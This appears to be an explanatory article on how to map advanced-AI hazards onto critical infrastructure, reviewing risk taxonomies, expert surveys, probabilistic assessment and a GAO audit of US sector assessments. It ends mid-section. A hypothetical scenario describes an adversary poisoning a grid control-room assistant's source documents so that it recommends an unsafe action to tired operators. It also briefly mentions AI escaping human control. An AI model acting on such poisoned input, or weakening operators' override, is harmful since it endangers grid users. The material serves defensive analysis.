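# Mapping advanced AI hazards onto critical infrastructure: cross-sector and sector-specific methods and their monitoring indicators

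## What does it mean to map an AI hazard onto critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power grids, hospitals, payment networks and water supplies. Mapping an AI hazard onto these systems means working out which of them it could reach, how their service would fail, how likely and severe the failure would be, and what to measure to see it coming. This is similar to drawing a flood map, except that location doesn't reliably show which systems are exposed. A hospital may use a model every day that runs in a data centre in another state, and the link between them is recorded only in a contract or a piece of software, if at all.

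Advanced AI means highly capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Infrastructure operators have for years used narrower prediction tools that each do one job, such as flagging suspicious card payments or odd turbine readings. Mapping the hazards of advanced AI is hard in large part because a utility can use the same general-purpose model in its billing office and its control room, and an attacker can use it too.

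### Infrastructure, sectors and functions

Congress wrote the standard American definition of critical infrastructure into law in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for legislators. It covers physical and virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government's early attempt to inventory these assets went badly. The national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and it included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually.

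Officials also group infrastructure operators into sectors, and the operators in each sector share a regulator or lead agency. The United States has 16 sectors: energy, dams, nuclear power and materials, water and wastewater, transportation, communications, information technology, financial services, health care and public health, emergency services, food and agriculture, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industrial base, government facilities, and commercial facilities.

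A critical function is a service society needs, whichever sectors deliver it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates infrastructure protection across the federal government, lists 55 of them in its *National Critical Functions Set*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2022 that nine fall under "connect", nine under "distribute", 24 under "manage" and 13 under "supply". When CISA (2019) released the list, its director, Christopher Krebs, presented it as a move away from an "individual, sector-specific lens". Medical care shows why that appealed, because hospitals provide it but soon can't without electricity, water and working computers, which all belong to other sectors.

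The table pairs three sectors with functions that rest mainly on them. CISA's list itself does not assign functions to sectors.

| Sector | Lead agency | Functions that rest mainly on it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | Treasury | Consumer and commercial banking; payment, clearing and settlement; insurance |
| Energy (electricity part) | Department of Energy | Generating, transmitting and distributing electricity |
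| Health care and public health | Department of Health and Human Services | Medical care; access to medical records; community health |

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Suppose a hospital's records system depends on an outside AI service, and one morning the service stops responding. Doctors in the emergency department no longer page through patients' charts, relying instead on the service's summaries of allergies, current drugs and recent test results.

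The outage is the hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is or who would suffer it. Deliberate attacks are hazards too, although American agencies often call them threats. Exposure is the people, equipment or services that the hazard can reach, which here include the patients on the wards, the pharmacy that fills orders from the summaries, and whoever is in the ambulance on its way in. A clinic across the road that does not use the service is not exposed. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes an exposed system more likely to fail or slower to recover. For example, the hospital may have no second supplier, or its nurses may have last practised with paper charts three years ago. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the size of the harm.

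This vocabulary comes from the study of disasters, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, gives close equivalents. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the UN's disaster-reduction office, treats risk as a function of the other three terms:

risk = *f*(hazard, exposure, vulnerability)

A hypothetical example shows why the separation is useful. Suppose the service goes down for a day once every two years, the hospital has 300 patients in its care when that happens, and with well-drilled staff 1 patient in 100 is harmed by late or mistaken treatment. The expected number of patients harmed is 0.5 × 300 × 0.01, or 1.5 a year. If the staff have never practised without the service and the rate is 1 in 20, the number rises to 7.5. The hazard and the exposure are the same in both cases, and only the staff's preparation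 differs. The hospital can improve that preparation by running drills, even though it can do little about its supplier's outages.

*Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021), which describes CISA's methods, instead treats exposure as part of vulnerability. For AI, it is probably better to separate them because one can rise while the other falls. For example, a hospital group might extend an AI service to ten more sites while improving the backups at each one, and a single figure for both would hide the increase in exposure.

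CISA defines its critical functions by the damage that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would do. Corruption can be harder to notice than an outage. A service that keeps running but omits a penicillin allergy from one patient summary in a thousand has corrupted the function without interrupting it, and weeks may pass before a doctor sees the pattern.

### Three routes from AI to a failing service

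People can use AI against an operator. Much of the worry is that attackers with capable models may find software flaws faster than a small utility can fix them, and may start targeting small utilities that were once not worth the effort. The most serious cases involve operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

Operators can also introduce the hazard themselves by using AI that fails or that someone has tampered with. The hospital's case is of this kind and can happen without an attacker. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024), a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the subject into these two routes, malicious use from outside and failure or weakness within.

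AI also burdens infrastructure without malice or malfunction, through the resources it consumes and its position as a supplier. Data centres draw electricity and cooling water from networks that also serve homes and hospitals. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that only a handful of companies build the models on which other sectors depend. An operator that relies on an outside supplier for a service it needs has a third-party dependency. When many operators share a dependency, they become liable to a common-mode failure, in which separate organisations fail at the same time because they rely on the same component or supplier.

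Average outage rates don't show the added risk when many hospitals share one AI supplier. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different supplier, and each supplier fails for one day every two years. Together the hospitals will have about 50 outages a year, spread across the calendar, and an ambulance can usually go to the next hospital. If all 100 use a single supplier with the same record, the average is still 50 outages a year, but every second year all 100 hospitals have an outage on the same day, and ambulances have nowhere else to go.

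ARI wants the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector: its assets must provide common functions, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and designation must meaningfully improve coordination. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that there were still 16 sectors in August 2026. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson he expected the leading models to be covered eventually, though possibly under an existing sector such as information technology. Designation matters for mapping because it would make an agency responsible for identifying what the AI industry consists of and who depends on it.

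A single event can involve more than one route. If attackers used AI to disable a model provider, the attack would reach the hospital as an outage of its records service. Identifying the routes still helps because their remedies differ. Fixing software faster does not help a grid that is short of power, and a second supplier does not prevent a break-in at the hospital itself.

### The steps of a mapping

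A mapping pairs one hazard with one function at a time. CISA (2019), for example, paired the supply of water with a hurricane, and elections with a cyber attack. Ten AI hazards and 55 functions make 550 pairs, far more than anyone can study closely, so analysts have to choose which to examine. The work for each pair goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a hazard, and make it narrow enough to reason about. "AI failure" is too broad. "A major model provider is unavailable for 24 hours" will do.
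2. Find who is exposed. Some hospitals buy the AI service knowingly. Others buy records software that has the service inside it, and may not know.
3. Trace how service would fail. CISA breaks each function into the smaller activities that produce it, and by the end of 2021 it had identified 3,319 of these across the 55 functions. For medical records, an analyst might ask whether staff can still identify a patient, see allergies and order a drug, and which of these gives out in the first hour and which in the twelfth.
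4. Judge likelihood and harm. The harm may be human, economic or psychological, or it may fall on an organisation's ability to do its job. It helps to fix a threshold in advance; one of Kolasky's examples is 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours.
5. Choose what to measure, so that the judgement does not go stale.

Tracing the failure also reveals weaknesses. Kolasky listed 14 kinds of weakness that could turn an incident into a national problem, including single points of failure, dependence on a common technology, a small number of providers, and unmanaged complexity. A hospital sector that relied on one or two AI suppliers could plausibly have all four.

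Likelihood is the weakest part of most AI mappings. CISA's analysts generally estimate it from an adversary's intent and capability, or from how often something has happened before. Unlike hurricanes, a day-long failure of an AI model that half a sector relies on has almost no record to estimate from. American policy may make this lack of data a bigger problem. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) rejects the "all-hazards" approach as one-size-fits-all and promises a National Risk Register, along with a method that "quantifies risk based on realistic assessments" and leaves speculative scenarios aside. Whoever compiles the register will have to decide whether hazards without precedent count as speculative.

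### Starting from the hazard or from the service

A cross-sector method applies one set of hazard categories, usually from a published list, to all sectors and follows the steps in the order above. A sector-specific method starts with how one sector operates and fails, and then examines what AI changes. Kolasky described both directions. Analysts can start with a threat and look for the functions most susceptible to it, or start with the question "what outcome can we not tolerate?" and work back to the hazards and weaknesses that might cause it.

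An analyst can start the mapping from the hazard or from the infrastructure. One who starts with the hazard "model provider unavailable for 24 hours" can ask the hospital, a bank and a power company the same question and compare their answers. One who starts with the hospital's emergency department notes that staff must give the right drug within minutes, then lists every way that could go wrong. The list might show that the locked cabinets that dispense drugs check each request against the same AI summaries the doctors use, so one fault would disable both the doctors' information and the safeguard behind it. A general list of AI hazards is unlikely to contain that detail. But an analyst who studies only hospitals will not notice that the banks use the same model.

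The methods differ more in where they start than in how much they cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day volunteer project that began in September 2026, covers several sectors but starts from services. Its organisers chose the functions most immediate to human life, including electricity, water, medical care and access to medical records. They are examining how AI worsens the position of small and rural operators that already lack money and security staff. CISA's list suits this purpose well, even though the agency drew it up to move away from a sector-by-sector view.

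### What an indicator measures, and when it moves

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to show whether a risk is rising or falling. A direct indicator measures the vulnerability itself, as tread depth does for a car's tyres. A proxy indicator measures something thought to move with the vulnerability, such as the distance driven since the tyres were new, which understates the wear if the driver brakes hard. A leading indicator, such as a slow loss of tyre pressure, changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator, such as last year's count of blowouts, changes afterwards.

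Each indicator has two labels: direct or proxy, depending on what it measures, and leading or lagging, depending on when it changes. Tread depth, for example, is both direct and leading. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial regulators, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sorts its suggested measures into direct and proxy indicators.

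For the hospital, a good direct indicator would be the number of hours the emergency department can work safely without the AI service, as timed in a drill. Drills cost money and take staff away from patients, so a regulator might settle for a proxy that is far cheaper to collect, such as the share of hospitals that buy from the largest supplier. That share does not show whether anyone can still use a paper chart. Counting the patients harmed in past outages would be more conclusive than either, but serious outages are rare, so the count may stay at zero for years whether a hospital is well prepared or just lucky.

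## How do cross-sector taxonomies classify the hazards?

A cross-sector method must start with a list of hazards, and several research groups have now drawn one up. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) divides risk assessment into identifying hazards and then analysing how likely and severe the harm would be. Most taxonomies of AI risk cover only the first stage, so an operator can use them to check for missed hazards but not to decide which to address first.

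### Lists drawn from the literature

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, identified 13 categories of systemic risk from a quick reading of 86 academic papers on the large-scale dangers of general-purpose models. To select the papers, three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 unique documents from a database search. Four of the categories concern power and conflict: weapons of mass destruction, threats to national security, the concentration of power, and AI that escapes human control. Six concern damage to democracy, basic rights, the economy, the environment, the flow of information, and animals or AI systems able to suffer. The other three are large-scale discrimination, failures of governance, and irreversible social changes.

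Uuk and colleagues use "systemic risk" in the broad sense of the European Union's AI Act, which covers any large-scale harm to society from the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the term usually has a narrower meaning, the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures.

The 13 categories don't include infrastructure disruption, so an analyst could file an AI-related blackout under security, economy or control, depending on its cause. The team's second list, which has 50 sources of risk (causes or contributing factors), is more useful to an operator. Several fit a hospital or utility quite well: dependence on particular AI providers, common platforms that create a central point of failure, staff who trust AI output too readily, and heavy reliance on AI in sectors such as finance and health care. A hospital's managers could check the list against their supplier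 contracts and mark which sources apply.

The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues cannot be used to set priorities. They put both lists in alphabetical order because a risk's importance may vary with time and context, and they took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. Risks are listed because academics have written about them. The team also called the taxonomy a first version and said they were coding the papers more thoroughly. Later researchers have mostly added the severity ratings, accounts of how failures develop, and likelihood estimates that the review left out.

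The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offers a larger list. Its compilers collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and could place most of them in 24 subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The subdomains fall into seven domains, which cover biased or toxic output, breaches of privacy and security, false information, deliberate misuse, people's reliance on AI, damage to society and the environment, and the failures and limits of AI systems. The repository also sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and when in the system's life it arises.

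This list can help a hospital check whether someone is responsible for each hazard. If doctors stop checking AI summaries against the chart, the hazard is "overreliance and unsafe use". If someone tampers with the summaries, it falls under "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks", and if criminals use AI to break into the hospital, it falls under cyber attacks. In most hospitals, different people handle these problems. The US government's three categories (attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design or use) are much coarser.

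Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, explicitly mentions disruptions of critical sectors, interference with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four systemic risks, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Infrastructure failure is not one of the four, although cyber offence or loss of control could lead to it. The code places duties on companies that build models, not on operators such as water utilities, but a utility can ask its AI supplier which of the four risks the supplier assessed and what it found.

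### Asking experts to rank the list

Saeri and colleagues asked experts how bad each of the repository's 24 subdomains could get by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their ratings. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

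For each risk in their own field, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody adds any AI-specific protections, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

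| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

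The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With pragmatic protections, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages are averages of people's beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They also warn against reading the 18 results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the survey did not ask that and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The order of the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first place from fifth. Rankings also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th of 24 when experts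 rated severity, but eighth when all of them picked the three risks that worried them most.

In the survey, experts scored how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, and information, national security and finance scored highest. Finance scored high for fraud, security flaws in AI systems and AI safety failures. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for discrimination, overreliance and loss of privacy.

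MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not give electricity its own vulnerability rating. The definitions on its website place power companies in "Trade, Transportation, and Utilities", so a grid operator gets the same rating as wholesalers, warehouses and every kind of shop.

The survey also counted exposure as part of vulnerability, so a bank trying to lower its score would not know whether to use less AI or prepare better for losing it. The organisers recruited participants from universities, safety institutes, governments and large companies for their knowledge of AI risk. These participants are better placed to judge what models may soon be able to do than how long a substation can run without its control software.

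The survey is probably most useful for finding gaps in an existing risk register. A bank, for example, can look up the risks that experts rate highly for finance and ask about any that its register omits.

### Five mechanisms in place of a list of threats

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sort risks by mechanism, meaning the ways in which AI changes how an infrastructure failure starts, spreads and ends. In their systematisation of knowledge (SoK) paper, they object that existing schemes leave this out, though they consider it the most important part. Those schemes sort risks by type of attack, by stage in an AI system's life, or by the kind of asset at stake. An engineer can label an incident correctly under all three and still not know why it caused a power cut.

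| Mechanism | Main question | Example of a probe question | Sources that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | How does AI change the skill an attack requires? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an adversary get in through the data, models and suppliers behind an AI system? | What do unauthorised AI tools leak? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How does an AI-related failure spread between systems? | What decides whether a cascade stops by itself? | 23 |
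| Control authority | Who controls the outcome under stress: staff, the AI or an attacker? | Can operators correct or override the AI during an incident? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect the failure, respond and recover? | Does reliance on AI erode the skills staff need in an emergency? | 35 |

Capability emergence includes defensive capabilities as well as offensive ones. AI can help a utility's security staff sort alerts and decide which flaws to repair first. But an attacker can try a new tool the day it comes out and loses little if it fails, while the utility must first make sure the tool will not interfere with a running plant.

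Infiltration pathways cover whatever reaches the AI system from upstream, including training data, documents the system consults, software updates, and staff use of unapproved tools ("shadow AI"). Once a compromised component is in use, its spread counts as cross-system propagation. Cross-system propagation also includes the way protective AI systems can make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another.

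Control authority concerns the difference between having an override and being able to use it. An operator may have the formal power to reject an AI system's advice but lack the time or information to do so, or may have learned to trust the system. Response capacity covers skills, tools, rules and budgets. The taxonomy also treats this capacity as prevention, since an organisation that keeps no inventory of its AI systems is easier to break into.

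#### What the 50 probe questions do

To build the framework, Thapa and colleagues wrote ten probe questions for each mechanism, 50 in all. They screened 250 documents on AI, security and infrastructure, dating mostly from 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226. They read each document and noted which of the 50 questions it helped to answer. A document could count towards several mechanisms, so the figures in the table add up to more than 226.

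Next they merged the questions into 21 categories, combining those that had the same focus, repeatedly drew on the same evidence, or could not be separated in practice. For example, they merged three questions, about who holds effective control, whether operators can correct an AI system, and how far they trust it, into "automation bias", the tendency to go along with a machine's advice. They kept the question about shadow AI separate because it raises distinct governance problems.

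The 50 questions were applied only to documents, so the framework has no data on how utilities would answer them. Some would still be useful to ask an operator. A control room could answer "Can staff override the assistant during an incident?" by running a drill in a morning. "What new offensive capabilities do frontier systems enable?" is better suited to a national security agency than to a small water company. Each mechanism has ten questions, a practical choice made for balance that does not imply the mechanisms are equally important.

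#### An AI assistant in a grid control room

The team's main example is hypothetical. A transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage lines, buys an AI assistant from a vendor. The assistant helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and decide what to do when something goes wrong. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor bulletins and the company's own procedures.

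An adversary corrupts one of the upstream sources. Later, when the grid is already under strain, the assistant recommends an unsafe action. The operator on shift is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, and accepts the recommendation because it resembles normal procedure. Without breaking any equipment, the action may put more stress on neighbouring systems by changing a protection setting or an assumption about which power plants should run. Meanwhile, other software picks up the same false information, and staff take longer to work out what is wrong.

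Analysts using a conventional scheme would classify parts of this case as data poisoning, supply-chain compromise or operator deception. Thapa and colleagues accept those labels but argue that the labels do not explain how a bad document became a problem for the whole grid. They use the five mechanisms to explain this. AI helped the adversary target the manipulation (capability emergence). The corruption entered through a source the assistant relied on (infiltration) and spread through shared data and connected tools (propagation). The operator had authority but could not exercise it well under pressure (control authority). Neither the company nor the vendor was sure who should investigate (response capacity).

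Each step suggests a different safeguard: checking where documents come from, limiting what the assistant may do, mapping which tools share its data, requiring a second person to approve actions above a set threshold, and rehearsing work without the assistant. Better software security alone would not address most of these steps.

Much of the chain could occur without an adversary. A manual that someone forgot to update could lead to the same bad advice, and the same tired operator might accept it. The CSIRO framework handles this case less well because it includes safety failures only where they touch on security concerns such as misuse, loss of operational control or weak incident response. An infrastructure operator that used the framework as its only checklist could miss some ordinary mistakes.

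#### How strong is the evidence for each mechanism?

The table lists 157 sources on capability emergence and 23 on propagation. Thapa and colleagues say these counts reflect how much has been published, not how often each mechanism occurs or how much it matters. Few people have studied failures that spread between sectors through AI, because such failures are hard to observe. The team writes only that AI "plausibly introduces new coupling pathways". This is a weakness because propagation is the strongest reason to analyze all sectors together, yet it has the least support.

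The framework's most practical product may be its measure of detection-to-containment latency, the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour until staff contain it or switch to a safe fallback. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy or speed, which leaves out the time staff take to respond. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in two seconds, but staff need ten minutes to confirm it, 20 to find someone authorised to disconnect the AI assistant, and five to switch to manual procedures. The latency is about 35 minutes, and a faster detector would not noticeably shorten it. A utility can time this in a drill, which makes it a direct and leading indicator of one vulnerability.

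### Turning a category into an estimated risk

Probabilistic risk assessment gives an operator a way to estimate the risk of a particular scenario, which none of these schemes does. Engineers used early forms of it in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear regulators now use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, presents a version for general-purpose AI.

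The nuclear method does not transfer directly to AI because it relies on listing a plant's parts, such as pumps and valves, looking up how often each one fails, and combining the rates. A large AI model has no such list of parts, its behaviour changes with updates and settings, and there is no past data on the worst failures. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place probabilities in rough bands, each ten times as wide as the one below, instead of giving exact figures.

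An assessment covers four kinds of "aspect": what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor then writes out the harm as a chain of events. It helps to work both forwards from the AI system and backwards from the damage, because each direction tends to reveal steps that the other misses.

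The grid assistant can serve as an example. The following probabilities are invented, and each one assumes that the steps before it have happened:

1. A corrupted document reaches the assistant during the year: 1 in 20.
2. The assistant turns it into an unsafe recommendation: 1 in 5.
3. The operator accepts the recommendation: 1 in 10.
4. The action causes an outage that costs $300 million: 1 in 20.

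The chance of the whole chain is the product:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year

That falls in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A loss of $300 million falls in the second of six severity levels, which starts at $200 million or 20 deaths. In the method's standard table, this combination has a risk level of 2 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The CSIRO team, however, placed its example on a day when the grid was already under strain. If tired staff accept half of the assistant's recommendations, and a strained grid turns a bad action into an outage one time in four, the result is:

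0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800

The risk level rises to 4. An assessor who used ordinary-day figures for an attack timed to a bad day would be wrong by a factor of 25. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how one step affects the next, but this is easy to get wrong, and the mistake would not be visible in the final score. Their requirement that assessors write down every assumption is therefore one of the best parts of the method, because it lets a reviewer who knows control rooms object to the assumption in step 3.

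The severity scale also involves judgement. Its levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The team set these thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on). It wanted a scale that grows faster and faster, as AI harms might when they cascade, but it did not derive the thresholds from data on real cascades.

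Single scores also hide differences that people care about. A 1-in-50 chance of five deaths and a 1-in-50-million chance of 5 million deaths are both rated risk level 4. The table is consistent, because the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in each case, but few regulators would treat the two risks alike.

Infrastructure operators would also face practical obstacles. The method assesses one AI system at a time, so a utility with a dozen would have to repeat the work or choose which to assess. A thorough assessment takes specialists from several fields and may need details the model's developer will not share. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but pushes scores upwards. The published tool was an early test version of a spreadsheet. Irigoyen and colleagues complain that AI risk assessment methods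 often remain theoretical and lack broad testing in real organisations, and this criticism applies here.

### Do shared categories make sectors comparable?

With a cross-sector taxonomy, banks, hospitals and power companies can all report against the same categories. A government cannot tell from the categories alone which sector needs help most, although the promise of such comparisons is much of the taxonomy's appeal.

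First, the government needs a common unit of harm. Financial failures mostly lose money and hospital failures lose lives, so ranking the two requires an exchange rate between dollars and deaths. The thresholds in the MIT survey pair $100 billion with 1 million deaths, or $100,000 a death. The lowest severity level in the probabilistic method pairs $10 million with a single death. Suppose one AI failure costs the financial system $100 billion and kills nobody, while another kills 50,000 hospital patients. The hospital failure is five times worse at $10 million a death, but the financial one is 20 times worse at $100,000 a death. A government that ranked sectors on either scale would be adopting its exchange rate, even though neither team set out to put a price on life and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

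Mapping hazards onto infrastructure also requires data on how exposed each sector is: how many operators use a given model, for which tasks, and with what backup. None of the taxonomies contains this information. The mapping also needs sensible sector boundaries, which the MIT survey lacks because it groups power stations with shops.

Likelihoods are comparable only if they refer to the same period and assumptions. The MIT survey fixed the period but defined "pragmatic" protections only vaguely, and the team acknowledges that experts may have pictured quite different policies.

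The hardest requirement is knowing what counts as failure in each service. A cross-sector taxonomy puts the loss of an AI supplier under "dependence on a provider" in every sector, but a day without that supplier might be a nuisance for a pension fund, dangerous for an emergency department, and anything from trivial to disastrous for a grid, depending on what the AI was doing. To rank these cases, analysts have to know how long each service can last without the AI. A common list was supposed to let them postpone gathering that sector-specific knowledge.

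Defenders of the taxonomies can answer that completeness and a common language have to come before ranking. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they argue that narrow methods tend to miss risks that arise from combinations. Uuk and colleagues say that a well-structured taxonomy helps people communicate and shows where knowledge is missing. For example, the CSIRO team would have written mainly about attackers if it had simply followed the literature. Because it had set aside a place for propagation, its source counts made the shortage of evidence there obvious.

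The case for a common language is even stronger. If one faulty model update affected a hospital, a bank and a power company in the same week, the hospital would record a clinical incident, the bank an operational loss, and the power company an equipment fault. Nobody would connect the three unless the reports shared a category.

This is a good argument for using taxonomies to find and record hazards, but not for using them to rank sectors. It also depends on the taxonomies being complete, which they are not yet. Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories omit infrastructure failure, and the CSIRO framework covers ordinary accidents only in part. Thapa and colleagues and Wisakanto and colleagues both warn that people who work from set categories may overlook anything that does not fit them. The taxonomies do not yet share a common language. A utility would have to choose between 13 categories, 24 subdomains,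 four named risks and five mechanisms, and its AI supplier and its bank would use "systemic" to mean different things.

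## What happened when governments assessed AI risk in every sector?

In October 2023 the United States tried to combine the cross-sector and sector-specific methods. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the lead agency for each sector to assess how AI could endanger that sector. The agencies were to work with CISA, which would consider risks that crossed from one sector to another. The first assessments were due within 90 days, by 29 January 2024, and the agencies were to repeat them every year. Nine agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election systems, which are officially part of the government facilities sector.

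The plan addressed the main weakness of a general list of hazards, its lack of detail about each sector, by relying on people who knew hospitals or power stations to fill in that detail. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the exercise, found that none of the 17 assessments had measured how large the risks were.

### Three categories, chosen in advance

CISA chose its risk categories before the agencies submitted anything. It held a workshop with them in November 2023, and in December it sent them a template and a preliminary list of three categories:

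- Attacks using AI, in which someone uses it to plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure.
- Attacks targeting AI systems, in which someone manipulates the AI that supports an operator's service.
- Failures in AI design and implementation, in which flaws in how people planned, built or ran an AI system make it malfunction or do something harmful that nobody intended.

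The agencies therefore started from a shared list, as in a cross-sector method, and then added their knowledge of their own sectors. CISA combined their work into an analysis that covered the same three types of risk, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The agreement between sectors is weaker evidence than it looks because every agency had received the same three headings.

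Some hazards fit none of the headings well. A data centre that draws so much power that a region runs short is neither an attack nor a malfunction. An outage at a model provider can make a well-designed AI system unavailable for a day. The executive order covered the use of AI within each sector, and both problems start outside the sector they affect.

The combined analysis did produce some findings that no single agency could have reached. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, sorted these into ten groups, such as forecasting and customer service. Most sectors had adopted AI for work they had already partly automated. The agencies also consistently expected adversaries to use AI to extend their existing cyber tactics.

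DHS drew on this analysis for the safety guidelines it published for infrastructure operators in April 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reported that operators were to monitor AI risks continuously with "repeatable methods and measurable metrics". Federal agencies had just failed to do this for whole sectors.

### What the auditors found

GAO took six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked whether each assessment addressed them fully, partly or not at all.

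| Activity | Assessments that addressed it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identified mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matched mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

To identify a risk fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the vulnerability, the likelihood and the impact. Most agencies covered everything except likelihood, which appeared in only one assessment. Without it, they could not evaluate the level of risk. Some of the matching was also very loose. For example, one assessment said there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name any. GAO withheld the names of the sectors because the information might be sensitive, so a bank or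 hospital cannot learn from the audit how its own sector did.

GAO checked only whether each element was present, so even the perfect score for identifying uses of AI does not show that agencies knew how their sectors used it. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the CSET workshop report, reviewed what agencies had published about finance, energy and water. The Energy Department's summary described AI that could help control energy equipment but did not specify whether it meant generative models or older prediction software. In other cases it was unclear whether anyone was using the AI yet. The CSET team also could not find out how many of the thousands of organisations in these sectors used AI, or for what. The agencies had listed ways in which a sector might be exposed without measuring the exposure.

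Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, rapid changes in AI and a lack of data. Of the 18 industry councils GAO asked, 17 said their agency had sought their views, so a failure to consult industry does not seem to have been the problem.

The template probably contributed more to the gaps in the assessments than the deadline did. It had no questions about the likelihood of each risk, the level of risk, or which mitigation went with which risk, and these are the same three activities that no agency completed. Most agencies told GAO they had followed the template. With another 90 days, they might have written longer answers to the same questions. Still, one agency estimated likelihood without being asked, so the others could have tried.

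### Ranking safeguards without a likelihood

Sixteen of the assessments listed mitigations, but a missing likelihood matters when someone has to choose between them. Suppose a power company can afford only one of three equally priced safeguards, each of which would completely prevent one kind of failure. The company knows roughly what each failure would cost, but two of its advisers disagree about how likely the failures are. All the figures here are invented.

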